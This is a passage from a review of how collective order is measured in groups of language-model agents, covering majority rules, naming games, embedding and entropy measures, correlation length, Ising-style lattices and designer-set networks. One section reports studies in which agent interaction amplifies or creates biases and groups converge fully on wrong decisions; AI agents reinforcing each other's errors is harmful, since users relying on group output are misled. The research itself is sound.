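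Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, disagrees. He used their prompt with six models and found that a strong majority of 75% was easy for them at any group size, but some models responded less to weak majorities as the group grew. When he gave GPT-4o the exact tally along with the list, its majority force no longer fell with group size. He concludes that the critical size is a limit of perception that arises when the model has to turn a list into a count.

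The tally experiment shows that supplying the count removes the decline, but another of Itkin's controls complicates his explanation. When he asked GPT-4o only which opinion was more common, its performance also stayed flat as the group grew. He uses this to argue that prompt length alone does not cause the decline. Like the letter-counting test, it also suggests that the model can find the majority in a long list when asked to. GPT-4o may be able to count but not do so reliably when asked which opinion it wants to support, which would fit both sets of results. The decline would then depend on both the model and the prompt, and a designer could remove it by displaying a tally.

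The two papers also define the critical size by different levels of agreement, so their estimates can't be compared directly. Itkin defines it as the size at which β falls below 1 and the majority disappears, while De Marzo and colleagues define it as the size at which unanimity becomes impractical. Itkin measured a constant β of about 1.9 for DeepSeek and therefore gives it no critical size. Under De Marzo and colleagues' definition, the same β implies a critical size of e^(2 × 1.9), or about 45 agents. The definitions also explain part of the gap between the two estimates for GPT-4o, 80 and about 900, although Itkin says his method overestimates β in small groups.

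### Sampling temperature in a naming game

Experimenters can change sampling temperature directly, unlike the noise in a fitted rule, so they can test whether it controls a group's order. De Marzo and colleagues compared temperatures of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 in groups of 50 and found no substantial difference in how agents followed the majority.

De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, varied it from 0.05 to 2.0 in a naming game. Each agent keeps a list of words. In each step, a random speaker proposes a word from its list to a random listener. In the classic game, if the listener already has the word, both discard all their other words. If not, the listener adds it. The group reaches consensus when only one word is left. In the paper's version, a language model answers yes or no for the listener, and a "yes" makes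 both agents keep only the proposed word.

The words in this game are closer to being interchangeable, as directions are, than the answers to a yes-or-no question. The program draws the initial words at random from a pool of 10,000, so no word starts with a systematic advantage, although a listener may still accept some words more readily than others.

Two rates describe the listener. It says yes to a word it already has with probability π, and to a word it lacks with probability φ. The classic game has π = 1 and φ = 0. When only two words remain, the order parameter is u = x − y, where x is the share of agents with only the first word and y the share with only the second. With z for the share that has both, a calculation for very large groups gives

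du/dt = (z/2)(3π − 2φ − 1) u.

A small lead for one word grows if 3π − 2φ − 1 is positive and shrinks if it is negative. The expression equals 2 in the classic game. Llama 3.1 8B at a temperature of 2.0 had a long-run π of about 0.55 and an early φ of about 0.50, so the expression was about −0.35. But φ fell as the game went on, and the groups reached consensus.

The effect of temperature differed between the three models. Over the temperature range, the time to consensus grew about fourfold for Llama but hardly changed for Mistral 7B. Temperature can have little effect when one answer's score is far ahead of the other's. With a gap of 10, the favoured answer still has a probability of 0.99 at a temperature of 2. Phi-3 14B in groups of 150 was slowest at the lowest temperature. Its agents accumulated more than 30 words each and did not reach consensus in 175,000 steps, although the paper's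 abstract says that consensus always occurred. At a temperature of 2.0, Phi-3 accepted about 4% of unknown words. Each acceptance clears a list, so this may have been enough to keep the lists short.

Sampling temperature is therefore not a general way to control noise in groups. The prompt's wording also adds some uncertainty. It lists the agent's words, followed by the question "Do we add w to the list?" A listener that already has the word could sensibly answer no, which would be counted in the game as a failure to agree. De Nobili and colleagues acknowledge that other wordings could change the rates, but did not test any.

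### Order in free text

When agents write open-ended answers, a researcher can either place the texts in a space or sort them into types. The first approach uses embeddings. If c is the average cosine similarity over all pairs in a group of N, and every embedding has length one, then the length R of the average embedding satisfies

R² = 1/N + (1 − 1/N) c.

R is the polarization formula applied to texts. Embeddings do not spread evenly in all directions, so even unrelated texts usually have a positive average similarity. If this average is 0.60 for some embedding model, 32 unrelated texts give R² = 0.61 and R = 0.78. That is well above the polarization threshold of 0.65 that Tunstrøm and colleagues used for ordered swimming in fish schools.

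A simple correction subtracts the baseline similarity c₀ and rescales the rest:

S = (c − c₀)/(1 − c₀).

S is 0 at the baseline and 1 when all texts have the same embedding. If the group's final answers have an average similarity of 0.80, the baseline for unrelated texts gives S = 0.50. But agents that have never communicated also give similar answers to the same question. If the agents' answers had a similarity of 0.75 before the first message, using that as the baseline gives S = 0.20, and most of the apparent order came from the question and from what the agents had in common at the start. A third baseline is the similarity between answers from different runs at the same round, which isolates agreement specific to one group. It would give an S near zero if discussion led every group to the same answer, so the right baseline depends on the claim being tested.

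*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people and agents in random pairs described the same abstract shape over 40 rounds, and each saw the other's description. Consensus, measured as the average similarity of the final descriptions, was 0.695 in groups of people only, 0.534 when a third of the members were agents, and 0.725 when three quarters were. However, the agents' descriptions were already much more alike than the people's before any contact, so one can't tell how much of the 0.725 came from interaction without subtracting each group's starting similarity.

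The score also doesn't show what the groups agreed on. In groups with few agents, about 80% of the final descriptions used analogies from everyday life, such as a rabbit. In groups where three quarters of the members were agents, only 5% did, and the members mostly listed triangles and squares. Embeddings can also fail to show disagreement, because two arguments for opposite answers share a topic and much of their vocabulary, so they may lie close together. When agents also vote, their votes are a better measure of which side they are on.

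Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, propose content entropy, which requires sorting the texts into types:

H = −Σ_k p_k log p_k,

where p_k is the probability of type k. With four types and logarithms to base 2, an even spread has an entropy of 2 bits and complete agreement has 0. If 29 of 32 agents give one answer and the other three each give a different one, H is 0.60 bits. Entropy treats all types as interchangeable and needs no coding as +1 or −1, so it extends easily to more than two options. It has a chance value too. Thirty-two agents choosing at random among four types will rarely be spread perfectly evenly, and their entropy averages about 1.93 bits.

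How the texts are sorted into types matters more than the entropy formula. If every difference in wording counts as a new type, 32 agents that all recommend the same plan can have the maximum entropy of 5 bits. Merging types lowers the entropy even though the texts haven't changed.

Fan and colleagues also measure how much the agents' embeddings change between rounds. They calculate one minus the cosine similarity between each agent's successive texts, then add up the results. This total is closer to a speed than a direction, because it rises equally whether the agents converge or scatter. It also grows with the number of agents, so comparisons between groups of different sizes should use the average per agent.

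### Agreement on a wrong answer

None of these measures depends on whether the agents' answer is right. If 32 agents all choose the same solution, then |n| = 1, c = 1 and the entropy is 0, whether that solution is right or wrong. Fan and colleagues warn that falling entropy shows agreement only in a formal sense, and that agents may converge because they have ignored important information.

Interaction can also move a group away from what its members would choose alone. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) reports that interaction can strengthen individual biases, create new ones or overturn individual preferences, and that these effects change nonlinearly with group size. The 2025 preprint adds that above a critical size, simulations settle into outcomes that a deterministic calculation can predict. That size depends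 on the model and the decision, according to City St George's, the senior author's university. AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus* mentions a follow-up study by De Marzo's team in which groups agreed completely on wrong decisions, but does not give the frequency.

When a question has a known answer, keeping the sign of the net opinion shows whether the group favors the right answer. El and colleagues multiply the net opinion by +1 or −1 according to the correct answer, so that +1 means all agents chose the right answer and −1 means all chose the wrong one. On the mathematics problems, groups switched from wrong to right more often than from right to wrong with all four models.

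They explain this with a version of the rule in which friendly neighbours who hold the correct answer have more influence than those who don't. For GPT-4o-mini, the weights are 2.29 for correct friendly neighbours and 1.98 for other friendly neighbours, plus 0.93 for every neighbour. The explanation is plausible, since correct answers may come with better arguments. But the rule estimates each agent's own leaning from embeddings of the persona and question. If those estimates miss part of an agent's tendency to find the right answer on its own, the fit can attribute that part to the influence of correct neighbours.

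Political statements have no correct answer to determine the sign, but the direction of change can still matter. With three of the four models, opinions drifted to the right over the rounds, but |n| cannot show this because it doesn't distinguish left from right.

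## Measures that depend on distance

Net opinion and entropy would stay the same if two agents swapped answers, because neither measure depends on who is close to whom. Correlation length, neighbour rules, density, rotation and position in the group all depend on distance. For agents in a chat, the obvious substitute for distance in metres is the number of communication links on the shortest path between two agents. How well this works depends on how each formula uses distance and on how densely the agents are connected.

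### Correlation length in starlings

Suppose six birds fly in a row, one metre apart, at 13, 12, 11, 9, 8 and 7 m/s. Their mean speed is 10 m/s, so their deviations are +3, +2, +1, −1, −2 and −3. Multiplying the two deviations in each pair of birds, then averaging the products for all pairs the same distance apart, gives the following values.

| Distance | Pairs | Average product |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 5 | 3.0 |
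| 2 m | 4 | 0.5 |
| 3 m | 3 | −3.3 |
| 4 m | 2 | −6.0 |
| 5 m | 1 | −9.0 |

The curve crosses zero at about 2.1 m, which is the correlation length. Distance only determines which pairs are averaged together and is not used to calculate the products.

Cavagna, Cimarelli and colleagues (2009), in *Scale-free correlations in bird flocks*, measured the correlation length of the three-dimensional velocities of starlings over Rome, in 24 flocks of 122 to 4,268 birds. Earlier work had found that a starling responds to about seven neighbours, but the correlation length was about 35% of the flock's size, in flocks from 9 to 86 metres long. Cavagna and colleagues compare this to the game of telephone, in which each player whispers only to the next, but a phrase can pass through many players before it is garbled, depending on the noise at each step.

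Deviations from a group's own mean add up to zero, so positive products at some distances require negative ones at others. The crossing from positive to negative is therefore not evidence of anything by itself, and Grigera (2021), in *Correlation functions as a tool to study collective behaviour phenomena*, calls it an artefact. The evidence from the starlings is that the crossing occurs at a distance proportional to the size of the flock. Cavagna and colleagues checked this by keeping the birds' positions and replacing their velocity deviations with artificial ones correlated only over a fixed, short range. The measured length then stayed close to that range and did not grow with the flock.

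Researchers disagree about why the correlations extend so far. Very low noise could explain the correlated directions, but the birds' speeds are correlated over equally long distances. *Colloquium* (2017) takes this as a hint that flocks sit at a critical point, the border between order and disorder. *Marginal speed confinement resolves the conflict between correlation and control* (2021) objects that flocks are too highly ordered to be near such a border in the usual sense.

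### A chat in which everyone reads everyone

Suppose six agents give an essay scores of 13, 12, 11, 9, 8 and 7, and each agent reads all the others. The deviations are the same as the birds', but all 15 pairs are one step apart, so the table has only one row. The average product is −14/15, or −0.93. Dividing it by the variance of the scores, 4.67, gives a normalized correlation of −0.20.

Any other six scores would also give −0.20. If u_i is the deviation of agent i, the deviations sum to zero, so

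0 = (Σ_i u_i)² = Σ_i u_i² + Σ_{i≠j} u_i u_j.

The last sum runs over N(N − 1) ordered pairs, so the average product is −Σ_i u_i² / [N(N − 1)]. Dividing by the variance, Σ_i u_i² / N, leaves

−1/(N − 1).

This is −0.11 for ten agents and −0.03 for 32, whatever the agents do, unless they agree completely, in which case the variance is zero and the ratio is undefined. A researcher who didn't know that group size alone sets the value could report that agents in a chat mildly oppose each other, and that they do so less in larger groups.

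Grigera distinguishes averages over one group from averages over repeated experiments. If a researcher runs the same question many times and subtracts each agent's average over the runs, the deviations within one run no longer have to sum to zero. The average pair correlation ρ is then 0 for agents that choose independently and 1 for agents that always end up on the same side as each other, provided that side varies from run to run.

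But ρ is still one number and not a length. It also adds little to the measures of order. If v is the average variance of an agent's answer between runs, the net opinion n varies between runs by

Var(n) = (v/N)[1 + (N − 1)ρ],

so anyone who knows how much the net opinion varies can work out ρ without looking at a single pair.

Physicists have the same difficulty with models in which every unit acts on every other. *Quantum magnetism on small-world networks* (2021) notes that length is not well defined in such systems and describes a replacement called the coherence number. This measure counts units instead of using distance, but estimating it requires groups of several sizes. Itkin gives a reason why the lack of a length may not matter. When all agents react to the same group-wide figure, the error from modelling them as one average agent shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of agents.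 When they react to their own neighbours, the error depends on the pattern of links and may not shrink.

### Counting steps along links

Step counts become informative when each agent reads only a few others. Flock modellers have used them too. *Density-Independent Model of Self-Propelled Particles* (2013) plots the correlation of velocities against the number of neighbour-to-neighbour steps between animals, rather than the distance in metres.

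*Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels* (Hirota, Nadayanur Sathis Kanna and colleagues, 2026) provides a good test case for text agents. Fifty agents in a ring estimated the time of day when an event would peak. In each round, an agent saw its own previous estimate and those of its five or seven nearest neighbours on each side, and was told to give equal weight to itself and to them. Clock times form a circle, so the polarization formula works on them directly.

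With gpt-5-mini at low or medium reasoning effort, neighbouring agents nearly agreed, but their estimates changed gradually around the ring, covering the full clock once. Polarization therefore stayed at about 0.01 in all 20 trials, which on its own would suggest random answers. Each agent had as many neighbours ahead of it as behind, so their average was its own time and it had no reason to change its estimate.

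A correlation function over steps detects this pattern. For 50 evenly spaced estimates and five neighbours on each side, the correlations at one to five steps are 0.92, 0.53, −0.06, −0.63 and −0.95. The correlation length is just under three steps. Random answers would give correlations near zero at every distance. The result is weaker evidence of how the pattern arose, because the researchers had assigned starting times that already ran around the clock in order. When they shuffled the starting times, the answers still ended up winding around the clock in both medium-effort trials, though two trials is a small sample.

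Hirota and colleagues then rewired the ring at random, keeping each agent's number of links the same. All 25 rewired groups agreed on a common time, so it matters which agents are linked, not just how many links there are. Rewiring also removes most of the range of distances over which one could measure a correlation length, because an agent with ten random links can reach up to 90 others in two steps and the group has only 50 members.

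The same problem limits the test that made the starling result convincing, which was whether the correlation length grows with the size of the group. In a flock of constant density, a hundred times as many birds make the flock about 4.6 times as long. In a random network with ten links per agent, the typical distance is roughly ln N / ln 9, which is 3.1 steps for 1,000 agents and 5.2 for 100,000. An increase of about two steps is too small for the test to show much. A correlation length measured in steps is useful for rings, chains and lattices, but of little use for most other networks.

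The number of steps between agents can still matter in those networks. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) reports naming games with 1,000 to 100,000 simulated agents that follow response rules extracted from four language models. Consensus took up to twelve times as long in the sparsest networks. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) uses eight networks of 16 agents. Every agent has three links, but the average path length differs between networks, which separates the effect of distance from the effect of having more neighbours.

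Another approach measures how much influence remains after each step. *Contagion Networks* (2026) follows an evaluator's preference through a chain of three text agents and back to the first. In one run, the coefficients for the three steps were 0.25, 0.11 and 0.19, with a product of 0.0055. The product averaged 0.013 over four runs, so hardly any influence remained after three steps. This measure is closer to the game of telephone than a correlation is, because two agents can give correlated answers even if nothing passed between them.

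The distance between two agents also depends on which links are counted. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) separates an exposure graph, which shows whose messages an agent has received, from an influence graph, which shows whose messages affected it. Every link in the influence graph is also in the exposure graph, so the shortest path between two agents is at least as long in the influence graph. In a chat where every agent receives every message, any two agents are one step apart by exposure, but they could be several steps apart by influence if each attends to only a few messages. A correlation length might then be worth computing, but only after estimating the influence graph.

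### Neighbours, density, rotation and position

Rules for how an animal responds to its neighbours can use distance in up to three ways. *Statistical Physics of Fish Collective Motion* describes the Vicsek model, in which an animal takes the average direction of all animals within a fixed radius, so distance determines which neighbours affect it. Other models also weight each neighbour by one over its distance. Many add a force proportional to d − d₀, where d is the distance to a neighbour and d₀ is a preferred distance. The animal approaches neighbours that are further away than d₀ and avoids those that are closer.

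Links can replace distance in choosing neighbours, and weighted links can replace it in setting how much each neighbour counts. Links may even describe some animals better than distance does. Starlings respond to a roughly fixed number of neighbours however far away they are, and according to the fish review, many animals respond to particular companions even when others are nearer. The force has no counterpart, because a link cannot be too short. The force also changes the distances between animals, and so affects who their neighbours are a moment later, whereas the links in El and colleagues' groups stay the same however the agents vote.

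Biologists can set distance directly in an experiment, and this method carries over to text agents. *Phase synchronization of fish schools through spatial gaps* (2026) measures the coupling between two subgroups of fish at gaps from 0 to 40 cm, where nearest neighbours within a subgroup are 5.5 cm apart on average. With text agents, one could place zero, one, two or more intermediaries between two subgroups and measure how the subgroups' answers vary together.

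Density is the number of animals per unit of area or volume. *Collective motion* (2010) writes the local density at distance r from an animal as n·g(r), where n is the average density and g(r) is above 1 at distances where neighbours are unusually common. In a network of AI agents, one can count the agents at each number of steps from a given agent (10, 10, 10, 10 and 9 in a ring of 50 with five neighbours on each side), but there is no area or volume to divide by. The closest substitute is the number of messages an agent reads per round, but it may not act like density. Crowding can make locusts march in the same direction, while in De Marzo and colleagues' experiments a longer list of opinions tended to weaken the majority's influence.

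Measuring rotation requires a centre and each member's angle around it. *dewi-kadita* (2026), a program for simulating fish schools, uses the group's average position as the centre. A network may have a most central agent, but the other agents have no angle relative to it. The nearest equivalent is the winding number, which Hirota and colleagues compute by going around a ring of agents, adding up the differences between successive agents' times, and dividing the total by a full circle. It was +1 in all 20 of their higher-effort trials. The winding number requires agents arranged in a ring and answers that lie on a circle, and it describes a fixed pattern, whereas milling fish keep moving.

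An animal's position in its group depends on the direction of travel, which distinguishes front from back. *Positional choice and robust collective behavior in fish schools* (2026) measures a school's length and width from the smallest rectangle around it with two sides parallel to its average direction. Links between agents can distinguish central agents from peripheral ones, but not front from back. In the large naming games on the most uneven network, committed agents at the best-connected positions could overturn a convention with a sixth of the number needed at random positions. In a full chat, however, every agent has the same position.

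### Language models as magnets

Some researchers give agents positions, so they don't need substitutes for distance. De Nobili (2026), in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, placed identical agents on square grids whose edges wrap around, with 10 to 35 agents on a side. Each agent was in the state "yes" or "no". At each step, a program picked an agent at random, told it the states of its four neighbours and asked which state it would like to have. This is the set-up of the two-dimensional Ising model, whose behaviour physicists know exactly.

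He first fitted the probability of answering "yes" as σ(2(h + Jk)). Here k is the sum of the four neighbours' states (+1 for "yes", −1 for "no"), J is the strength of the neighbours' pull, and h is the agent's own preference. For all three models he tested, h was much larger than J. The neighbours' pull was strongest for Llama 3.1 8B, with J ≈ 0.35 and h ≈ 2.8 at the lowest temperature. By this fit, an agent whose four neighbours all say "no" would say "yes" 94% of the time. The prompt may be partly responsible, because it asks what the agent would like and gives it no reason to agree with anyone.

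De Nobili then compared groups of different sizes using finite-size scaling, as Cavagna and colleagues did with flocks. At the critical point of a magnet, correlations extend across the whole grid, so the peak susceptibility grows as a power of the side length. The exponent is 1.75 for the Ising model and 0 for independent units. He found exponents of 1.02 for Llama, 1.75 for Phi-4-mini and 2.01 for Mistral 7B.

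Phi-4-mini's exponent matches the magnet's exactly, but its fitted J was about zero, which means its agents ignored their neighbours. Correlations cannot spread between such agents, so De Nobili calls the match a coincidence. A researcher who reported only the exponent would have claimed a critical point.

His explanation for Mistral, ordinary small fluctuations, fails because these give the same susceptibility at every group size. The likelier cause is how he combined the runs. He swapped the labels in half the runs to balance the preference for "yes", then averaged all the runs together. For Mistral, the size of the net opinion settled near 1.0 with one labelling and 0.5 with the other. That difference alone gives a variance of 0.0625, even if no run fluctuates. His formula multiplies the variance by the number of agents, 1,225, and divides by the temperature, 1.2, which gives 64, compared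 with a reported peak of about 80. This contribution grows in proportion to the number of agents, which gives an exponent of 2. Plotting the correlation against distance on the grid would have been a more direct test.

### Noise that agents choose

Wang (2026), in *Collective order from language models without communication, memory or shared context*, studied what noise does in such groups, using Claude Opus 5.5, Qwen3.8-27B, GPT-6.2 Astra and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. He began with a single agent that was told it was a spin in the Ising model at a stated temperature. With neighbour sum k, such a spin should point up with probability

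1/(1 + e^(−2k/T)).

With three neighbours up and one down, k is 2, and at T = 4 the spin should point up 73% of the time. All four models always gave the more likely state, at every temperature, although two of them worked out the correct probability in their reasoning. They had no random number to choose a state with, and when a tool supplied one, their choices followed the formula.

This matters because a group without noise can get stuck. Wang put 81 agents on a triangular lattice, nine on a side, where each has six neighbours and takes one of three roles. Two neighbours with the same role are in conflict, and the goal is to have no conflicts. If three of an agent's neighbours have one role, two have another, and one has the same role as the agent, the agent has one conflict, and switching would give it two or three. If every agent in conflict is in this position and always picks its best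 option, no agent switches again and the conflicts remain.

He gave the agents a die, a tool that draws a role at random using weights the agent chooses, and did not tell them when to use it. In 96 separate queries about the position just described, Claude Opus 5.5 left its role 21 times, each time after a weighted roll. Its average weights were 0.74 for staying, 0.26 for the move that adds one conflict and 0.003 for the move that adds two. The other models almost never left (0 of 496 queries for GPT-6.2 Astra, 0 of 2,096 for Qwen and 4 of 2,096 for DeepSeek), and no model left without using the die.

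Wang put these rates into a simple simulation, which predicted a 94% chance that a lattice of Claude agents would reach zero conflicts within 40 rounds, and at most an 8% chance for lattices of the other models. The real lattices matched these predictions. Claude's reached zero conflicts at round 22 from one starting state and at round 34 from another. From the first state, GPT-6.2 Astra and DeepSeek stopped at 17 conflicts and Qwen at 22. Two lattices per model is a small sample, but the large differences between the models in the single-agent queries make the result more convincing.

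Claude's noise has no single level that can be compared across groups, unlike the noise in a flock or a magnet. The ratio of its first two weights corresponds to a temperature of about 1, and the ratio of the last two to about 0.2. It also never rolled the die when it had no conflict, whereas a fixed temperature high enough to free the stuck agents would keep disturbing a finished lattice. Physicists look for a critical point by plotting correlation length against noise, but here there is no obvious quantity to put on the horizontal axis.

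Sampling temperature does not provide one either. According to Wang, raising it changed the wording of answers but not how often agents picked a costlier option. In De Nobili's study, it did change the order of two of the three groups. The results may differ because Wang's models reasoned before answering, while De Nobili's small models replied with a single word.

### Agents that move

In Wang's other experiment, 12 agents, six heading in each direction, travel along three parallel lanes of 40 cells. They see two cells ahead and behind, and they send no messages. In five of eight runs, the agents formed one-way lanes, and the direction of each lane varied between runs. Lanes formed in all four runs with Claude, with or without the die. With GPT-6.2 Astra, they formed in one run, which used the die. Without the die, about three of its 12 agents were blocked in an average round. Two agents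 that meet head-on usually see slightly different surroundings, so their answers can differ enough for them to pass without a random draw.

An earlier benchmark, SwarmBench, gave agents more tasks and let them send short messages. Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Swarm intelligence*, tested 13 models on a grid where each agent saw a five-by-five square of cells. Scores were generally highest for flocking, and only two models ever pushed an irregular obstacle out of the way. Those models are long out of date, so the scores are of historical interest, but the effects of distance and density may be less dated. Widening the view from three cells to five generally helped, while widening it to seven helped little or even hurt. Adding agents improved pushing but made foraging worse, probably because of congestion.

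When agents move, polarization can also be computed with its original formula. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) applies the formula to agents on a grid and counts those that stay put as zero, which lowers the result even when all the moving agents go the same way. If half the agents move north and half stay put, polarization is 0.5.

### From grids to text

In Wang's lattice experiments, each agent receives a list of its six neighbours' roles but is never told its own position. An agent with six links in any other network would receive the same kind of list. The agents do not write messages, but reading a neighbour's current role gives them the same information as a message stating it. The results should therefore transfer to text agents that report one short state to a few fixed neighbours.

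These results do not transfer to a full chat, where the task becomes impossible. If 81 agents all count as neighbours and have only three roles to share, at least 1,053 pairs will have the same role and so be in conflict. The results also do not show what happens when neighbours send arguments. An agent that always returns the majority state may respond quite differently to one well-argued message from the minority. One could test this by running the same lattice twice, once with bare states and once with two-sentence reasons, and comparing the correlations at each number of steps.

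The results with moving agents are harder to transfer. The lanes form because two agents can't occupy the same cell and because each move changes who sees whom, while any number of text agents can hold the same opinion. In several SwarmBench tasks, the messages an agent received predicted its next action better than what it saw did, but the content of messages was only weakly related to whether the group succeeded. Ruan and colleagues conclude that the groups coordinated mainly by watching each other and their shared surroundings, which agents that only exchange text cannot do.

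## Communication links and turn schedules set by a designer

Biologists have to find out who responds to whom in an animal group. For example, they analysed tracked flocks and found that a starling responds to about seven neighbours, and that these neighbours change as the birds fly. In most groups of AI agents, a designer writes the communication network into the program before the first message, as El and colleagues did with their link matrix. The program usually also fixes when each agent speaks.

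### Network statistics that describe the program

A hub is a member with many more links than the others, and centrality scores rank members by how well connected they are. Modularity measures how far a network divides into communities. It is the share of links that fall inside communities, minus the share expected there if links were placed at random while each member kept its number of links. Suppose ten agents form two communities of five, with 19 links inside the communities and one between them. The modularity is about 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45.

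When a designer fixes the links between agents, anyone with the code can compute modularity, hubs and centrality before the first run, and the values stay the same whatever the agents do. In a study of ants, such values would be evidence about the ants. Mersch and colleagues learned only by tracking their workers that they fell into three groups. Finding out how strongly an agent reacts to what it reads over a link, or how a given network affects the group, still requires experiments.

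### More links, better or worse

Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, vary the links while keeping the agents identical. Ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, play a game for 20 rounds. Each agent sees its own history and an anonymous summary of the last group result, for example that the group's total was too high. After round 1, the program adds one-way observation links, each showing one agent another's past actions. The links carry no messages or payoff information. The number of links ranges from 0 to 90, and with 90 every agent observes the other nine. The study has 1,080 episodes, 12 for each combination of game and condition.

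In three of the six games, the action that attracts a single agent broadly serves the group too. The first is a guessing game where ten numbers must add up to a hidden target. The second is a stag hunt that pays the hunters only if all ten join. The third is a bandit game, where one agent's trial of an unknown option can inform the rest. Ilami and Heydari call the other three games misaligned. In a public-goods game, each agent is tempted to contribute little. A variant of that game pays nothing unless contributions reach a threshold. In El Farol, agents decide whether to visit a bar that is enjoyable only when it isn't crowded.

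The table gives the group's total score, with later rounds counting slightly less. A higher score is better in every row. The last column compares four ways of arranging 40 links.

| Game | No links | 90 links | Best and worst arrangement of 40 links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 1,823 | 2,031 | Less than 2% apart |
| Guessing | −8,640 | −5,665 | No significant difference |
| Stag hunt | 2,082 | 2,408 | No significant difference |
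| Public goods | 9,299 | 5,514 | Hub 8,870, barbell 6,189 |
| Public goods with threshold | 3,628 | 2,793 | Hub 3,567, barbell 3,110 |
| El Farol | 192 | 125 | Hub 163, barbell 110 |

More links helped in the bandit and guessing games, made no reliable difference in the stag hunt, and hurt in the three misaligned games. Scores did not change steadily as links were added. In the threshold game, the score fell to 3,057 at 40 links, rose to 3,572 at 70, and was lowest at 90.

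Ilami and Heydari explain the pattern by imitation, which spreads whatever the group is already doing. In the public-goods game, the agents mostly copied low contributions. Agents running a more generous model might copy high ones, so the harm may depend on the model as well as the game. The experiment used only one model, so it did not test this.

The barbell network has two tightly linked communities joined by a single bridge, with a modularity of 0.45. It scored lowest in all three misaligned games, 13% to 33% below the best arrangement. Ilami and Heydari suggest that each community settles into the harmful behaviour by itself, and that too little outside influence crosses the bridge to correct it. This explanation fits the public-goods game, where the barbell scored far below the other three networks, better than it fits the other two games. A regular network, in which all agents have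 equally many links, spreads behaviour fastest by the researchers' measure, yet its scores of 124 in El Farol and 3,135 in the threshold game are within the margin of error of the barbell's. Both networks lack strong hubs, which may matter as much as the single bridge. Four networks are too few to separate these explanations, and the researchers do not attribute the effect to any single property.

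Models of evolution often predict the opposite, that tight communities protect cooperation. In those models, cooperators who cluster together earn more than cheats, and successful strategies spread. The agents in this experiment could not copy success because the designer had set up the links so that agents could not see what others had earned.

### How strongly agents use a link

An observation link guarantees only that one agent's actions appear in another agent's prompt. To estimate how much they matter, Ilami and Heydari fitted a regression to the logs. It predicts the change in an agent's action from the average last action of the peers it observed, the average last action of the peers it did not observe, and its own last action. (A later section deals with statistical tests of influence.)

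In the stag hunt, the coefficient was 0.66 for observed peers and −0.04 for the others, so agents moved towards the peers they could see. The coefficient for observed peers was 0.49 in the guessing game and 0.16 in the bandit game, so the same links can carry very different amounts of influence in different games. These coefficients are averages over all links, so they don't show which individual links mattered.

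The El Farol coefficients, −0.10 for observed peers and −0.46 for unobserved ones, are harder to interpret. The researchers read the −0.10 as avoidance of observed peers, which makes sense in a game about crowding. But every agent also received feedback on the crowding. A reaction to that feedback alone would make both coefficients negative and similar in size, since agents observed a little under half of their peers on average. The coefficient for observed peers was much closer to zero, so agents may have avoided crowds in general while partly copying the peers they saw.

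### Pairing agents that already agree

Some programs choose links by a rule instead of using a fixed list. Saab and Abdallah (2026), in *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations*, tested such rules in a naming game. Ten agents, running on four small models, each choose one of ten meaningless labels in every round. The program pairs the agents, shows each one its partner's label and rewards a match. Because the models' weights are public, the researchers could record the probability each agent assigned to each label.

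Under the similarity rule, the program pairs only agents whose label probabilities were close in the previous round, so two groups that drift apart stop meeting. Of 189 runs, 21 ended with all agents using one label, but that agreement did not last through the final 20 rounds in any of them.

The rule also left some agents without a partner for long periods, which could prevent agreement by itself. The researchers therefore kept the same agents active in each round but paired them at random, and 31 of 189 runs ended in agreement. When they kept only the number of pairs and also chose the participants at random, the figure rose to 78. In another test, every agent had a partner in every round but the program still matched similar agents, and none of 27 runs ever reached agreement. Similar partners and unequal participation thus both hindered agreement. In a third of the runs in each set, agents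 had no record of earlier rounds, and none of those runs ended in agreement.

Here the network is again partly a finding, because the number of cliques and which agents end up in them depend on the agents. But the pairing rule makes agents mostly meet others like themselves, so a researcher who found this pattern in the log would only have rediscovered the rule.

The experiments also show that linked agents can have little influence on each other. In one mixed group, agents running on the model Yi and agents running on other models saw each other's differing labels about a thousand times in each direction, under each of three pairing rules. The Yi agents adopted the label they saw in 1.5% to 3.0% of cases, and the other agents adopted a Yi agent's label in 0.4% to 5.7%. Yet groups of only Yi agents agreed in all 18 runs under one of the same rules. So the strength of a link can depend on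 which models it connects, and a diagram of who met whom would not show this.

### Two agents that copy each other

The designer also decides when agents update. In an example with two agents, each adopts the other's current answer when it updates. Agent A starts at +1 and agent B at −1.

| Step | Both update together (A, B) | They update in turn (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | +1, −1 | +1, −1 |
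| 1 | −1, +1 | −1, −1 (A updates) |
| 2 | +1, −1 | −1, −1 (B updates) |
| 3 | −1, +1 | −1, −1 (A updates) |

When two linked agents start with opposite answers and each copies the other's answer, the update schedule alone determines whether they agree. If they update at the same time, they swap answers forever and the net opinion stays at 0. If they take turns, they agree after one step, on the answer of the agent that waited.

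Simultaneous and one-at-a-time updates still give different results when copying is slightly random. Suppose each agent adopts the other's answer with a probability of 0.95 and the opposite answer otherwise. This is roughly the probability that the fitted rule of El and colleagues gives for GPT-4o-mini with one friendly neighbour on mathematics. If both agents update together, the probability that a disagreeing pair still disagrees after one round is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, and an agreeing pair is equally likely to stay in agreement. In the long run they disagree half the time, and a stronger link only lengthens each period of agreement or disagreement. If they update one at a time, they agree 95% of the time.

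El and colleagues mention that synchronized updates can cause such oscillations. In most of their settings, agents that changed sides more than twice were the second most common type, after agents that never changed. Some of this switching may come from the schedule. Simply counting switches in their variant with random update times wouldn't settle this, because those agents reconsider four times per run on average instead of eight and so have fewer chances to switch.

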